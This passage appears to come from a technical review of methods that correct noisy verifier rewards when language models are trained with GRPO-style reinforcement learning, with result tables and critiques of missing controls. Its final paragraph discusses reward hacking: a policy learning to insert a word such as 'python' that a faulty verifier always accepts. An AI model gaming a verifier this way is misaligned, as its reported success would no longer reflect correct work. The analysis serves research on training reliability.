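Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate, ρ−, during training from the policy's current answers. A small language model rechecks some of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected (about 10%, according to Gupta and Joshi). Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. The small model rechecks 60 of the rejected answers and finds 12 correct, which suggests that about 120 of the 600 were correct. If all 400 accepted answers are correct, ρ− is about 120 / 520, or 23%.

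This estimate adjusts as the policy changes, but it depends on the small model's accuracy. If the model also accepted 5% of the wrong answers in the example, the estimate would rise to 26%. Rechecking only rejected answers provides no information about the false-positive rate.

### Results with known error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues first tested the backward correction in their Dr. GRPO experiment with random flips. They trained for 10 epochs with one random seed. Each cell in the table shows the accuracy without the correction, repeated from earlier, and then the accuracy with it.

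| Model and problems | Correct labels | J = 0.8 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 71.1 → 71.8 | 69.4 → 71.2 | 65.9 → 70.6 | 62.2 → 68.3 | 48.4 → 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 60.1 → 70.6 | 59.8 → 71.0 | 53.0 → 68.5 | 50.2 → 54.7 | 35.0 → 38.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | Not tested | 39.7 → 43.3 | Not tested | 34.2 → 39.1 | Not tested |
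| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | Not tested | 51.0 → 51.7 | Not tested | 52.6 → 53.0 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | Not tested | 39.5 → 45.2 | Not tested | 24.9 → 31.6 | Not tested |

The correction raised accuracy in all 16 comparisons, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. However, accuracy rarely reached the level achieved with correct labels, and at J = 0.3 Qwen3-4B was still 21 points below it.

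Llama-3.2-1B is the odd case because its corrected runs at J = 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 beat its run with correct labels by 3 to 5 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regularizer. But an unbiased correction can at best reproduce the clean update with extra noise. A simpler explanation is that the settings were poorly tuned for this model, so a stronger reward term would have helped with correct labels too.

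### Results with reward models

The researchers then used real reward models and the rates estimated from altered solutions.

| Policy and algorithm | Problems | Reward model | Correct labels | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 74.3% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 74.3% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 65.7% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
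| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 65.7% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 78.4% | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 78.4% | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | APPS programs | RM-Mistral-7B | Not reported | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | APPS programs | RM-Mistral-7B | Not reported | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The smallest gain, on APPS with Llama-3.2-1B, amounts to about five of the 3,765 test problems.

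Another set of GRPO runs, which used the corrected rewards but kept the ordinary standard deviation, shows how much such results can vary by chance. GRPO cancels that correction exactly, as El Mansouri and colleagues point out, so these runs should have matched the uncorrected ones. Accuracy was 3.7 points lower with Llama3.1-8B-ORM and 0.8 points higher with AceMath-7B-RM. Mathematically equivalent methods can differ only through chance or numerical details, though El Mansouri and colleagues take the drop as evidence that GRPO needs both parts of the correction. The full correction raised GRPO's accuracy by 2.7 and 2.8 points, less than that drop.

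A developer with 1,494 labelled questions could also train on those questions directly, using the answer key. El Mansouri and colleagues present their method as a way to train with few labels, but they don't compare it with this alternative.

Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without correction when false negatives depended on the answer's format. Such errors are systematic, so the derivation does not cover them. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

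### Is the gain due to the correction or to a stronger reward term?

Subtracting the group mean removes ρ+ from the corrected reward, so each corrected Dr. GRPO advantage is the uncorrected one divided by J. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of rates for all questions, which makes J a constant throughout training. The corrected objective is then

(1 / J) · reward term − β · KL = (1 / J) · (reward term − Jβ · KL)

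This is equivalent to uncorrected Dr. GRPO with a KL weight of Jβ and a step size multiplied by 1/J. At J = 0.3, the correction has the same effect as lowering β from 0.01 to 0.003 and making each step 3.3 times as large. In a setup with β set to zero, like that of Rad and colleagues, the correction would change only the step size.

The optimizer complicates this equivalence. El Mansouri and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam, which largely cancels any constant multiplier on the gradient. They also limited the gradient's length to 1, and larger gradients reach that limit more often. The lower KL weight may therefore have been the main change. Yet at β = 0.01, even with J = 0.3, the KL endpoint is close to 100% accuracy with or without the correction for any question the starting model sometimes solves. If the penalty mattered, it was probably because it slowed the policy's improvement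 during limited training.

An obvious control is to train on the uncorrected rewards with a KL weight of Jβ and several learning rates. El Mansouri and colleagues did not run it, and Gupta and Joshi describe no such control for Cai and colleagues' method. Until someone runs this control, the Dr. GRPO gains show only that a stronger reward term helped in these settings, which a developer might also have found by ordinary tuning.

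El Mansouri and colleagues reported only one control, the 50-step clipping test mentioned earlier, which they ran with and without the correction. The table shows the results for ordinary PPO clipping.

| J | Neither | Clipping only | Correction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 51.3% | 57.0% | 58.0% | 61.0% |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.3 | 41.8% | 48.5% | 47.4% | 56.2% |

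Clipping alone helped about as much as the correction alone, and the two together helped more, so the correction has an effect beyond that of clipping. However, any change that speeds up learning, including a larger step size, has an advantage in runs this short.

If the error rates varied between questions, the correction would do more than rescale the objective. Dividing each question's rewards by its own J would restore the balance between questions with reliable and unreliable labels, but it would also amplify the rewards from the noisiest questions. El Mansouri and colleagues leave this to future work. The clean-variance estimate for GRPO also changes the balance between questions, so a single constant can't reproduce its effect.

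### Rechecking rejected answers

A developer can instead fix individual labels. TinyV, a method by Xu, Li and colleagues, sends each answer that the rule-based checker rejects to a small language model and rewards the answer if the model judges it correct.

Repairing the labels can restore a training signal to groups in which the checker rejected every answer, which a rate correction cannot do. Early in their GRPO runs, the rule-based checker found no correct answer for 50% of the questions. When language models rechecked the same answers, that share fell to 35%, so the repaired labels could give the policy a signal on another 15% of the questions.

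According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, TinyV raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points (from 51.8% to 54.5% in one comparison) and made each training step 6% longer. The TinyV paper's headline figure, a gain of up to 10% in pass rates, is the largest improvement on any benchmark. The survey also describes another hybrid of rules and a model that gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time.

Gupta and Joshi also note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported. This rate matters because the combined verifier accepts an answer if either the checker or the small model does. Suppose the checker has ρ+ = 0.01 and ρ− = 0.2, and the small model has ρ+ = 0.05 and ρ− = 0.1. If their errors are independent, the combination has ρ+ = 0.06 and ρ− = 0.02, and J rises from 0.79 to 0.92. On a question that the policy solves half the time, the share of the GRPO update that remains despite the errors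 rises from 0.80 to 0.92. At a 5% success rate, that share falls from 0.79 to 0.65, because the harm from extra false positives outweighs the benefit of fewer false negatives. TinyV's training questions were chosen for their low pass rates, so the small model's false positives could have offset some of its benefit early in training.

### Errors that a rate correction does not fix

Correcting for an average rate fails when the reference answers are wrong. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates and trained on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong labels. The correction did no better overall than ordinary GRPO and scored at least 3 points below GRPO with correct labels. On database questions with natural annotation errors, it gave no consistent improvement, and with one model it did significantly worse than GRPO. Models trained with it were 5% to 16% less accurate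 than models trained on the corrected questions.

A single average value of J scales the helpful updates from correct references and the harmful updates from wrong ones by the same factor. To reverse the harmful updates, a developer would need to know which references are wrong, and could then fix or remove them instead. Gupta and Joshi found that only rechecking the labels had worked for this kind of error.

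Correlated errors also make the clean-variance estimate, Z, unreliable, because its formula assumes that errors within a group are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* reports a correlation that calls this assumption into question. If the errors on a question's answers tend to agree, they add less variation within the group than the formula subtracts. Z is then too small on average, and dividing by its square root makes the update too large. If the correlation comes only from differences between questions, the formula still holds within each question, but a single pair of error rates is wrong for most questions.

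According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either rate correction on false positives that the policy can learn to produce. The formulas give little reason to expect either correction to help. If a verifier accepts every answer containing "python", the backward correction gives all of those answers the same positive reward, right or wrong. As the policy uses the word more often, J falls towards zero, and a developer who kept the rates up to date would multiply the faulty reward by an ever larger number. Online rechecking would not reveal the problem, because it examines only rejected answers and the verifier accepts every answer with the word in it.
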